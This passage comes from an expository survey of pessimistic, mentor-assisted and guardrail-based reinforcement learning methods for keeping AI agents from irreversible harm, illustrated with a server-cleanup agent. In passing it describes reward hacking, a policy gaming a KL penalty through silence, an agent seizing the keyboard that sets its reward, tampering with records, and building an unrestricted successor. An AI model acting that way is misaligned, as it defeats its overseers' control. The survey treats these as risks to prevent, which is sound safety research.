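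This is a good argument against pessimism when mistakes do little harm, as with slot machines, but not when a single trial deletion may permanently lose 990 points.

How a penalty varies from case to case can matter more than its size. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, proved that a mildly pessimistic estimate can generalise worse than an extremely pessimistic one if the mild penalty treats equivalent situations differently. Suppose two servers differ only in name, and the records cover only one. A penalty based on the records makes the agent delete an obsolete cache on the familiar server but keep an identical one on the other. Subtracting 50 points from the estimated value of every action on both servers would be far more pessimistic but wouldn't change any decision. In an experiment with a simulated robot arm, the researchers got better results by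 training the policy to act consistently across rotated versions of the same task than by only adding the rotated examples to the data.

Caution in offline training may also fail to carry over to later learning. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained reasoning models with different degrees of conservatism and then let them continue learning from an imperfect reward model. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward to score well without doing what people want. The more conservative the initial training, the more damage reward hacking did later, although developers often assume that a conservative start protects against it. The pattern held in all three conditions, but three are too few to establish a general rule.

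### The choice of models

Chris Gaskett reported in 2003 that a reinforcement learner can perform badly if it always assumes the worst, and proposed mixing the worst case with the ordinary estimate. One reason for the poor performance is that maximin ignores how likely each model is. Suppose the agent adds a far-fetched model in which a full disk destroys records worth 991 points overnight. The worst case is now −991 for leaving the directory alone and still −990 for deleting it, so maximin chooses deletion. It would do so even if the agent assigned a 99% probability to the directory being in use. CVaR is much less sensitive to far-fetched models. If this one has a weight of one in a million, it lowers the worst-5% average for leaving the directory alone by only about 0.02 points.

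Developers can have the agent discard unlikely models before it finds the worst case, and the pessimistic agent of Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter has a setting for this. But the choice of cut-off can then determine what the agent does. Suppose leaving the unrecognised directory alone loses 30 points under every model because nightly jobs fail. If the agent drops models with a weight below 5%, the worst case for deleting is −10, so it deletes the directory. If it drops only those below 2%, the worst case for deleting is −990, so it keeps the directory. The agent may have no good evidence for whether the unrecoverable model should have a weight of 1%, 3% or 6%.

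No pessimistic rule helps if every model makes the same mistake. If all the networks in an ensemble have learned that a directory untouched for 90 days is obsolete, they may all predict +10 for a folder of annual tax records. The standard deviation is then 0, and the expected value, lower confidence bound, CVaR and worst case are all +10. Networks with the same design and training data are especially likely to share errors. In the digit experiments, the most cautious policy used 2,000 networks with different random starts and still labelled 11% of clothing images as digits when it scored them one at a time.

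Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst produces caution only if the system is uncertain about the right things. A developer can check this before deployment by leaving one kind of directory, such as databases, out of the training data and seeing whether the networks disagree about deleting them. If the networks all confidently recommend deletion, increasing λ or planning for a smaller α will not protect the next unfamiliar kind of directory.

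## An agent that avoids unprecedented events

A pessimistic rule protects a system only if at least one of its models predicts the harm. Developers cannot list every bad outcome in a complex environment, so they cannot program an agent to avoid each one. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that considers so many models of the world that some predict disaster after almost anything new. They proved that, with enough pessimism, the agent probably never causes an event that has never happened before, even if no one has identified that event as dangerous.

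### How the agent chooses

A world-model ν gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. The agent starts with a very large set of world-models, each with a positive weight w(ν). After every step, it multiplies each weight by the probability ν assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The set must contain the true environment, μ. Cohen and Hutter don't assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes or that it will ever see the same situation twice.

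To choose an action, the agent ranks the models by weight and keeps the most probable ones until their total weight exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. It then follows the policy that achieves

max over π of min over ν in M_β of V_ν(π),

where M_β is the set of models it has kept and V_ν(π) is the expected future reward from policy π if model ν is true. Later rewards count for less, and values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The minimum is the policy's pessimistic value.

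In the three-model example, β determines whether the agent considers the unrecoverable loss at all.

| β | Models kept | Worst case for deleting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Obsolete | +10 | Delete |
| 0.95 | Obsolete, recoverable | −10 | Leave alone |
| 0.98 | All three | −990 | Leave alone |

At β = 0.85, the first model's weight of 0.90 is enough on its own, so the agent deletes the directory even though the expected value of deleting is −21.4. An agent that is "85% pessimistic" can therefore be more reckless than one that averages over the models. At β = 0.95, the agent makes the right choice, but only because of the possible loss of 10 points. If deleting gained even 1 point under the recoverable model, the agent would delete the directory at β = 0.95 too. Only a model's weight determines whether it stays in the set, so an unlikely model drops out whether it predicts a loss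 of 990 points or 990 million.

### When the agent asks its mentor

A pessimistic agent has little reason to experiment, so it might never discover that an untried action is good. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor who can act in its place. The agent also keeps a weighted set of models of the mentor, which it updates whenever the mentor acts. At each step it does the following:

1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights.
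2. It calculates X, the value of behaving like that mentor in that world.
3. It calculates Y, the highest pessimistic value of any policy.
4. It draws a random positive number Z.
5. It lets the mentor act if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

Suppose Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If X is 0.7 and Y is 0.4, the agent has a 15% chance of asking. If X is no higher than Y, it asks only when Y = 0, which means every policy might lead to zero reward from now on. Developers have to keep the true rewards slightly above zero so that this condition does not keep recurring.

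The comparison of X and Y detects missed gains rather than danger. On a scale where the directory payoff of −990 becomes 0 and +10 becomes 1, leaving the directory alone scores 0.99. At β = 0.98, Y is therefore 0.99 and X can be at most 1, so the agent asks at most 0.5% of the time and usually leaves the directory alone.

### The three results

With probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. As long as a plausible pair of models predicts that the mentor would do better, the agent keeps asking occasionally and observes the results. The models it keeps then come to make the same predictions about the results of the mentor's behaviour, and the agent either does at least as well as the mentor or learns that the predicted gain was not real.

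These results describe what happens in the limit but not how long it takes to get there. The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current situation and doesn't count any damage the agent has already done, so protection against irreversible harm has to come from the third result.

Let E be an event, such as "the agent has just deleted a directory that another user created". Formally, an event is a set of possible histories that each end with an action. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

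1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the initial weight of the true environment and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. As β approaches 1, so does this probability. The event can still happen for the first time if the mentor causes it. A computer must be able to check for E within the time and memory limits that define the set of world-models, but the developer doesn't need to know how to write that check.

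Therefore, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that its mentor would never take, as long as a computer can check for such actions within the same limits.

### Why past experience does not remove the caution

The proof uses an imaginary world-model, μ_E, that matches the true environment exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. For example, E could be the deletion of another user's directory, if no one has done so before.

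1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. The ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, c_E.
2. The weight of the true model rarely falls far. The chance that it ever drops to 1/k of its initial value is at most 1/k.
3. If the weight of μ_E is above 1 − β, the agent must keep this model, because the models it discards have a total weight below 1 − β.
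4. According to μ_E, an action that causes E leads to zero reward from then on, so its pessimistic value is 0. The agent prefers any policy with a positive pessimistic value. If there is none, Y = 0 and the mentor acts.

A million successful deletions of the agent's own caches would therefore leave the caution in place, because μ_E predicts every one of those successes.

The required β can be very close to 1. Suppose w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.1. To keep the risk of causing E below 5%, 1 − β must be below 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00005, so β must be above 0.99995. The developer can lower the required β by letting the mentor take all the actions at first, while the agent learns about its environment. If that raises the weight of the true model to 0.5, a β above 0.9975 is enough. More complicated events need a higher β. If a model's weight halves with each extra bit in its program, an event that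 takes ten more bits to describe has a c_E about 1,000 times smaller. Nobody knows w(μ) or c_E in practice, so a developer cannot calculate a safe β from the formula.

### What the theorem leaves out

The protection against an event ends once it has happened. If the administrator deletes one directory that belongs to someone else, that event has a precedent. Deleting someone else's payroll records may still have none, but protecting against it requires a higher β because it takes longer to describe. The agent must also have observed something that distinguishes the event. If a live database and a cache look identical in everything the agent has seen, no event in this sense separates deleting one from deleting the other.

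Harm can also build up from familiar steps. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails 0.5. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is. An observer testing the choices for bias will eventually become 99% certain that the coin is not fair, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

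The observer becoming certain is itself an unprecedented event, but the theorem covers only the action that completes an event. If β is high enough, the choice that takes the observer past 99% certainty is probably the mentor's, and it comes after the agent has made most of the earlier choices. Similarly, an agent could delete the spare copies of a file one by one, with a precedent for each deletion, and an administrator's routine clean-up could then remove the last copy.

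The method therefore assumes that the mentor is safe, but this doesn't require the mentor to recognise every dangerous plan. If an administrator acting as mentor would never run a certain sequence of 40 commands, that keeps the agent from running it, even if the administrator couldn't say what the sequence does.

Harmless novelties are a bigger practical problem. The first use of a better compression tool is as unprecedented as the first deletion of a database. Cohen raised this doubt in a forum post with the same title as the paper (michaelcohen, 2020). He was unsure how useful the agent would be with a β high enough to be safe, and thought it might never become much better than people. The paper gives a more optimistic view, in which a 99% pessimistic agent should still act on any pattern that is at least 99% likely to be real, and people often miss such patterns.

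Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in reply to the post that avoiding drastic actions in new situations is an underrated way to prevent the worst outcomes. But he compared the proposal to penalties for side effects and objected to both on the grounds that it is unclear whether any method that uses no information about human values can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

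A moderate β might prevent some dangers. Cohen considers an agent with one theory that its reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and another that it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that gives enough weight to the second theory has a reason to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both theories expects little reward from seizing it, because the operators would be unhappy and the first theory would then predict a low reward. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and don't claim that it settles the matter.

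The full agent is also impossible to run in practice, because it has to update an enormous set of models and find the worst case among them for every policy. Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that searches for a simple model consistent with the past but predicting a bad outcome for the agent's plan. He warns that such shortcuts could invalidate the safety results.

### When an imitation model is too permissive

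Developers of language models already use a simpler way to discourage strange behaviour. They first train a base model to imitate human text, then train it further to earn rewards, with a penalty for departing from the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖b) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/b(a)),

where π(a) and b(a) are the probabilities that the new policy and the base model give to action a. If the base model gives an action zero probability, any policy that might take it gets an infinite penalty.

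*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this protection can fail in novel situations because the base model only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose an administrator would never wipe an unfamiliar server. A careful imitation model has no evidence about such servers, so it gives wiping a probability of 0.1%. A policy that always wipes the server then has a divergence of log(1/0.001), or about 6.9, from the imitation model, but an infinite divergence from the administrator's real behaviour.

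They proved that after any simple unprecedented event E, a policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward with only a small total divergence from an ideal Bayesian imitator. The proof mirrors the one from 2020. For every model of the administrator, there is another that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues maximum reward, so nothing observed before E can refute it. Such unrefuted possibilities make an agent cautious when it takes the worst case over world-models, but they make an imitator permissive when it averages over models of a person.

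More training data helps surprisingly little. The complexity of the simplest event that is still unprecedented grows with the amount of data, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and received rewards when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total divergence from the base model over the conversation could not exceed 10 or 20. With a limit of 20, it learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Starting the silence used much of the allowance, but continuing it used very little, since the base model soon assigned a high probability to more silence. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations.

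Another language model compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher better than the trained one about 89% of the time at a limit of 20 and 85% at a limit of 10. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can exploit simple patterns in an imitation model. It doesn't test the full theorem, and a silent teacher is much less harmful than a catastrophe.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person gives it. Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0 that the administrator would delete a directory, and 0.7, 0.8 and 1 that the administrator would keep it. The pessimistic imitator deletes the directory with probability 0, keeps it with probability 0.7, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the true model of the administrator is among the plausible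 ones, the penalty for departing from this imitator is at least as large as the penalty for departing from the administrator's real behaviour. Cohen and colleagues have no practical way to compute the imitator. They suggest that an ensemble might be a first step, but hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible.

Neural networks trained to imitate an expert can also fail because their uncertainty collapses in situations the expert never visited, as *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes. The paper's remedy keeps uncertainty high in those situations, which encourages the learner to explore. Exploration is useful in a simulator but dangerous when a single trial could delete the only copy of a file.

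Pessimism about the reward is easier to put into practice. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared training with and without the KL penalty. Removing the penalty led to reward hacking with an ordinary reward model, but improved the policy when the reward model was trained to be pessimistic.

### Blocking actions with a cautious theory

Pessimism can also work as a filter on another system's actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates an upper limit on the probability of harm and rejects an action if the estimate is too high. The simplest version multiplies each theory's weight given the data by the probability of harm according to that theory, and looks for the theory with the largest product.

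In the three-model example, let "harm" mean an unrecoverable loss. The average probability of harm from deleting is 3%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would allow it. The cautious guardrail instead multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm under that theory, which gives 0, 0 and 0.03. It picks the unrecoverable theory because its product is the largest, and blocks the deletion because harm is certain under that theory. Bengio and colleagues proved that, with enough independent data from an unchanging source, the true probability of harm is no higher than the chosen theory's estimate.

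For data that change over time, a second version keeps every theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all more probable theories. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any of these theories gives. If α is below δ times the initial weight of the true theory, this value is an upper limit on the true probability of harm at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ. As with β, the choice of α can determine whether the guardrail blocks an action. At α = 0.02 it keeps the unrecoverable theory and blocks the deletion, but at α = 0.05 it drops that theory and allows the deletion.

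The researchers tested these guardrails on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a reward was too high. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that used the average probability of harm. No tested value of α therefore made the theorem's guardrail clearly both safer and more useful than averaging. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

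A cautious set of theories can also help prevent an agent from tampering with records. Suppose one theory predicts when deletions do harm and another predicts when the server records harm. While the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both and can block the first attempt to tamper with the records.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) place a guardrail around a system that only makes predictions. The guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted odds of harm from releasing it are too far above those from abstaining. They argue that the system is unlikely to hide harm in a coordinated way if its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, which are easy to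 make in an unfamiliar directory.

### A simpler successor

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses an ordinary average instead of the worst case. The agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new.

If the agent gives probability p to a future in which every reward is −L, its expected value is at most

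1 − (L + 1)p.

A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value is −1 or lower. With L = 999, this happens if p is at least 0.2%. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent never causes an event before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant, so each extra bit doubles the L required. Unlike the 2020 result, this one holds with certainty and does not depend on the weight of the true environment. The paper also gives a rate at which the agent catches up with the best of several mentors.

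A single precedent may not be enough for this agent. It can cause an event for the nth time only if

n log₂²(n + 1) > L × 2^(−K(E) − C).

If the right-hand side is 100, the first nine occurrences must come from mentors, so a single unusual deletion by an administrator would not be enough to let the agent copy it.

The agent is still not computable, and it still treats good and bad novelties alike. It may even hand over control at step 1,000,000 just because that number has a short description. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that each mentor inherits the results of others' actions, which makes it harder to guarantee that no mentor ever completes a catastrophe. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who took over afterwards might be unable to stop it.

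*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents whose hypotheses can leave some probabilities unspecified. These agents average over the uncertainty they can quantify and assume the worst about the rest.

### Narrow concepts and vetoes

Some informal proposals try to build caution into what a system learns from examples. In the "burrito problem", which Christiano (2016) quotes in *To me, the most natural way*, a system is given five burritos and five other objects and then has to make a burrito. The simplest rule that separates them may be so broad that it allows a burrito containing a deadly toxin. A conservative system would learn a simple rule that covers the five burritos and as little else as possible, while still allowing a sixth.

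Suppose the maintenance agent sees five thumbnail caches that were safe to delete, all untouched for 90 days, and five directories in current use. The description "untouched for 90 days" separates the two groups, but it also covers annual tax records. The narrower description "a thumbnail cache untouched for 90 days" excludes the tax records and still lets the agent delete a sixth such cache.

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, preferred to keep many hypotheses about what a burrito is and make the object most likely to be one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also an alignment researcher, doubted that this would be as cautious. If the examples included fresh burritos and the counterexamples included stale ones, the system might make something fresher than any real burrito, or even an object that fools people into being certain it is a burrito. Similarly, a server agent looking for the directory most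 likely to be obsolete would first choose the one with the faulty date of 1970. Yudkowsky allowed that a system with enough different hypotheses might still be conservative.

An agent could also reject a plan because of any single doubt. Suppose it breaks a plan into parts and predicts a value for each: +8 for freeing space, +2 for tidying the server and −5 for removing files that nobody recognises. The average is about +1.7, so an agent that averages the values would go ahead, while one that uses the lowest value would reject the plan. The second agent needs an acceptable default for when every plan has a flaw, because an agent that never acts is useless. Gathering information while keeping options open may be a better default than doing nothing.

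## Learning safely when a single mistake is final

An agent that works on a server for months has to keep learning, but it cannot find out by trial and error which deletions are fatal. Some learning theorists have therefore asked how else such an agent could learn, and how much help it would need.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions it has never tried. From then on, one gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives a reward of 0 per step, and the agent can't reverse its choice. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The maintenance agent would face it if a disk were failing and it had to run one of two undocumented commands, one that repairs the disk and one that erases it.

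No learner can guarantee a good result here. If a learner picks the first action with probability q, it reaches Heaven with probability q in the world where that action leads there, and with probability 1 − q in the world where the second action does. One of these probabilities is at most 0.5, so in one of the two possible worlds the learner ends up in Hell with probability at least 0.5. Over a million steps, its expected regret in that world is about 500,000 or more. Experience doesn't help, because the first useful observation comes after the choice.

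Any guarantee therefore needs a further assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort the usual ones into three groups.

| Assumption | Usual forms | On a server |
|---|---|---|
| All errors are recoverable | The environment resets, or the agent can get from any state to any other | Someone restores the whole server after each mistake |
| Prior knowledge | The agent knows which actions are catastrophic, or knows a safe policy | The agent has a complete list of directories it must not delete |
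| Outside help | A mentor shows the agent what to do when asked | An administrator answers questions |

The first group also includes definitions of regret that don't count past errors, so an agent in Hell is scored as performing perfectly. A list of forbidden directories helps only with the dangers its author thought of, so the remaining option for unfamiliar directories is outside help.

### Survival as a product of chances

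In 2024, Plaut and colleagues studied an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. At step t it is in situation s_t and takes action a_t. The payoff μ_t(s_t, a_t) is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product

μ₁(s₁, a₁) × μ₂(s₂, a₂) × … × μ_T(s_T, a_T).

When the outcomes of steps are multiplied together, a single fatal step makes the product 0, however good the other steps are. Small risks also build up. An agent with a 99.99% chance of getting through each deletion has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 of them.

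Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues require total regret, not just the average per step, to shrink towards zero as T grows. This is possible even though a longer run gives more opportunities for disaster, because the developer chooses T in advance, and an agent set up for a longer run asks more questions and applies a stricter test of familiarity.

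The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The agent learns about danger only from the mentor's answers.

### When advice carries over

An agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it needs a way to apply old advice to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation", which means that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If m(s) is the mentor's action in situation s, the assumption is

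|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖,

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. The left side is the difference it makes to use the advice from s′ in situation s. Suppose L is 1, and the administrator once approved the deletion of a cache at a distance of 0.02 from a new directory. If the agent deletes the new directory without asking, the chance of catastrophe is at most 2 percentage points higher than if it had followed the administrator's advice for that directory.

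Plaut and colleagues proved that a mentor and local generalisation are not always enough to keep an agent safe. If the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks towards zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section does not help the agent identify it in another.

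Suppose there are 10,000 sections and L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each wrong action has, on average, only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe through all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive results therefore also assume that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of answers. Rules of the form "delete if untouched for more than c days" have a VC dimension of 1. Whether a single directory is deleted or kept depends on c, but under no value of c is the more recently touched of two directories deleted and the other kept. The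 mentor in the proof does not meet the simplicity assumption because the number of sections grows with T.

With this measure, the theory also assumes that situations do not concentrate too heavily on a few hard cases. Using a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, removes the need for this assumption but excludes even the simple age rule.

### Asking when the nearest precedent is too far away

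The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a check for unfamiliar situations. The learner gives a weight to each policy in the class and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. At each step:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its record of unfamiliar cases for the most similar one in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If the distance to that case is greater than a limit ε, the agent asks, does what the mentor would do, and adds the case to the record.
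4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. On a random share of steps it asks anyway, so that the learner can update its weights.

Only precedents for the proposed action count. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent proposes deleting a directory. The nearest recorded directory is at a distance of 0.005, but the administrator kept it. The nearest directory that the administrator deleted is at a distance of 0.2, which is more than ε, so the agent asks.

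The learner limits how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits the harm from each disagreement. The agent acts without asking only when a close precedent exists, so each mistake adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe.

In the formal version, the agent takes its own proposed action on the random checks even if the mentor gives a different answer. This simplifies the proof, but a real agent should follow the mentor's answer.

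### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe might achieve little else. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent using essentially the same method also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Their proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

The first reduction converts a standard learner, which receives the right answer after every step, into one that receives it on only about k randomly chosen steps out of T. If the standard learner's regret over k steps is at most R(k), the new learner's regret over T steps is at most (T/k)R(k). With answers on a tenth of the steps, the learner makes roughly ten mistakes for each one the answers reveal.

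The second reduction adds the distance check. If the learner disagrees with the mentor on at most R steps, the total extra risk is at most LεR. The number of mistakes can grow with T, but with a suitable ε the harm from each mistake shrinks faster, so the total extra risk goes to zero.

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and splits its lost reward into two parts. One part comes from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same situations, and the other from ending up in worse situations. To limit the second part, the proof treats moving into a bad set of situations as the "catastrophe" in the earlier problem. The agent never observes payoffs, so it behaves the same whichever set counts as bad, and the safety guarantee covers all such sets at once. If the total extra risk is at most ρ, the agent loses at most (T + 1)ρ in reward.

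The final theorem says that the regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The exponent is below 1, so the average regret and the share of steps with a question both go to zero. The comparison is between two separate runs from the same start. If the mentor would reach Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the agent's regret is therefore T − 1. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent that faces unlimited situations and never gets a reset.

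The agent becomes about as good as its mentor, so an agent mentored by a reckless administrator would be reckless too. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will do better than its mentor.

### Two earlier results with a mentor

Plaut and colleagues compare their theorem with two from 2019, one by Kosoy and one by Maillard and colleagues. Both 2019 theorems concern agents that ask for help in settings where some mistakes are permanent.

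Kosoy's method, delegative reinforcement learning, lets the agent hand some decisions to an adviser. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and updates their probabilities as it learns. If the adviser takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent's performance approaches the best possible, even if the adviser's does not. Suppose the adviser is an administrator who never deletes a live directory but chooses the fastest of ten clean-up methods only one time in ten. The agent could learn to use the fastest method every time.

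Maillard and colleagues let the agent request roll-outs, which show what happens over several steps from the current state. Their regret bound depends on how bad an irreversible action can be in the particular environment. In the worst case, the bounds on regret and on the number of roll-outs both grow in proportion to T.

Both results require a finite number of states, and their regret bounds grow in proportion to that number. A server described by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states. Measuring the distance between situations avoids this problem, but the guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions grows.

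### What the bounds imply for practice

The table shows how the theoretical limits scale over a million steps. The values leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they do not predict how many questions a real agent would ask.

| | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, 2024 algorithm | 250,000 | 720,000 |
| Questions, 2025 algorithm | 100,000 | 530,000 |
| Limit on distance (ε), 2025 algorithm | 0.01 | 0.28 |
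| Steps before questions fall to 1% of steps, 2025 algorithm | 10¹² | 10⁴⁴ |

If each question takes an administrator three minutes, 100,000 questions take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. That number of questions assumes the directory's age and size are enough to describe it. With ten features instead of two, the agent would ask on more than half of all steps. Reviewers this busy would also make more mistakes, as the research on deferral found.

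The safety guarantee needs even longer runs to be useful. In two dimensions, with the unknown constants set to 1, the agent may disagree with its mentor on about 115 of the million steps. Each disagreement can add 0.01 to the chance of catastrophe, so the bound is 1.15, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound falls to 1% only for runs of about 10²² steps.

The main difficulty is the number of precedents needed. A grid with ten points along each dimension needs 100 cases to cover two dimensions and 10 billion to cover ten.

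These bounds describe the worst case. If the directories on a real server fall into a few dozen tight groups, the agent needs far fewer precedents. Plaut and colleagues also expect that the agent could ask far fewer questions if it started with a set of past cases. But they say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation and needs exact distances between situations.

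The design is more useful than the numbers. A developer can add a distance check to almost any learner and require a precedent for the specific action, not just a familiar-looking directory. The theory also implies that an agent should ask most often when it starts work in a new place. If it has asked nothing in its first week on an unfamiliar server, it has no good reason to act on its own there.

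### Learning without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable when the agent needs one. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with a safe fallback action. At each step, the agent either commits to a policy it learned earlier or abstains by taking the fallback action. Abstaining always scores 0, and the agent doesn't learn what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited.

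An input's distance from 0 measures how unfamiliar it is. Committing has a positive payoff at 0, and that payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance. Inputs arrive independently from one fixed distribution.

Liaw and Plaut first prove that caution is necessary. Suppose half of all inputs are at distance 2, a quarter at distance 4, an eighth at distance 8, and so on. Each group adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. Now let the payoff from committing be

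1 − L‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the distance of input x. An agent that always commits on the first step has an expected loss of L times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once, so they fail in this way. Waiting a fixed number of steps before the first trial does not help, because the next input is just as likely to be far away.

The second theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero. Suppose a run lasts T steps and every input is at distance T from the point 0. In one possible world committing always earns 1, and in the other it always earns 1 − LT. Both worlds fit what the agent knows about the point 0, and abstaining doesn't reveal which one it is in. With T = 1,000 and L = 1, an agent that commits even once loses at least 999 in the bad world, while one that never commits forgoes 1,000 in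 the good world. If the two worlds are equally likely, any agent's expected regret is at least about 500. In general it grows in proportion to T, so the average regret per step doesn't shrink toward zero as runs get longer.

Between these extremes, the agent can learn from inputs that are only slightly unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around 0 with a radius of ln T, the natural logarithm of the number of steps, and divides it into small cubes called bins. For each bin it records the average payoff from committing so far. It abstains in a bin for good once

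average payoff + margin for chance + margin for differences within the bin < 0.

Otherwise it commits. Outside the region it always abstains.

Inside the region, the agent therefore acts unless the evidence shows that acting is harmful. Suppose five deletions in one bin have an average payoff of −2 and the margin for chance is 3. Ignoring the small margin for differences within the bin, the upper estimate is +1, so the agent deletes again. If the average stays the same, after twelve deletions the margin is about 1.9 and the upper estimate is just below 0, so the agent stops, having lost 24 points. An agent that used a lower confidence bound would have avoided this loss by never starting, but it would not have discovered which bins were good.

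The agent abstains outside the region regardless of the evidence, even if every nearby bin inside the region has turned out well.

The algorithm's expected regret grows no faster than

(L + σ²) T^((n + 1)/(n + 2)) (ln T)^(n + 1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the payoffs. The first term covers learning inside the region. The second covers the opportunities the agent misses by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the share outside the region shrinks as the radius grows, so the average regret goes to zero. This can be slow. In two dimensions, ignoring constants, the first term is smaller than T only for runs of more than about 10²⁰ steps. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T, so for shorter runs the bound doesn't show that learning is better than doing nothing.

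The region also protects the agent only if L is small enough. In units where a correct deletion gains 1, wrongly deleting the unrecognised directory loses 99. Over a million steps, the radius is about 13.8. If L is 1, a loss of 99 can occur only at distances above 99, outside the region. If L is 10, it can occur at a distance of 10, inside the region, where the agent would delete directories as an experiment. The radius does not depend on L because the difference L makes becomes negligible compared with T in the long run.

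Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every run length T, because any loss, however large, can be absorbed if T is large enough.

### Experiments with a mentor in unfamiliar games

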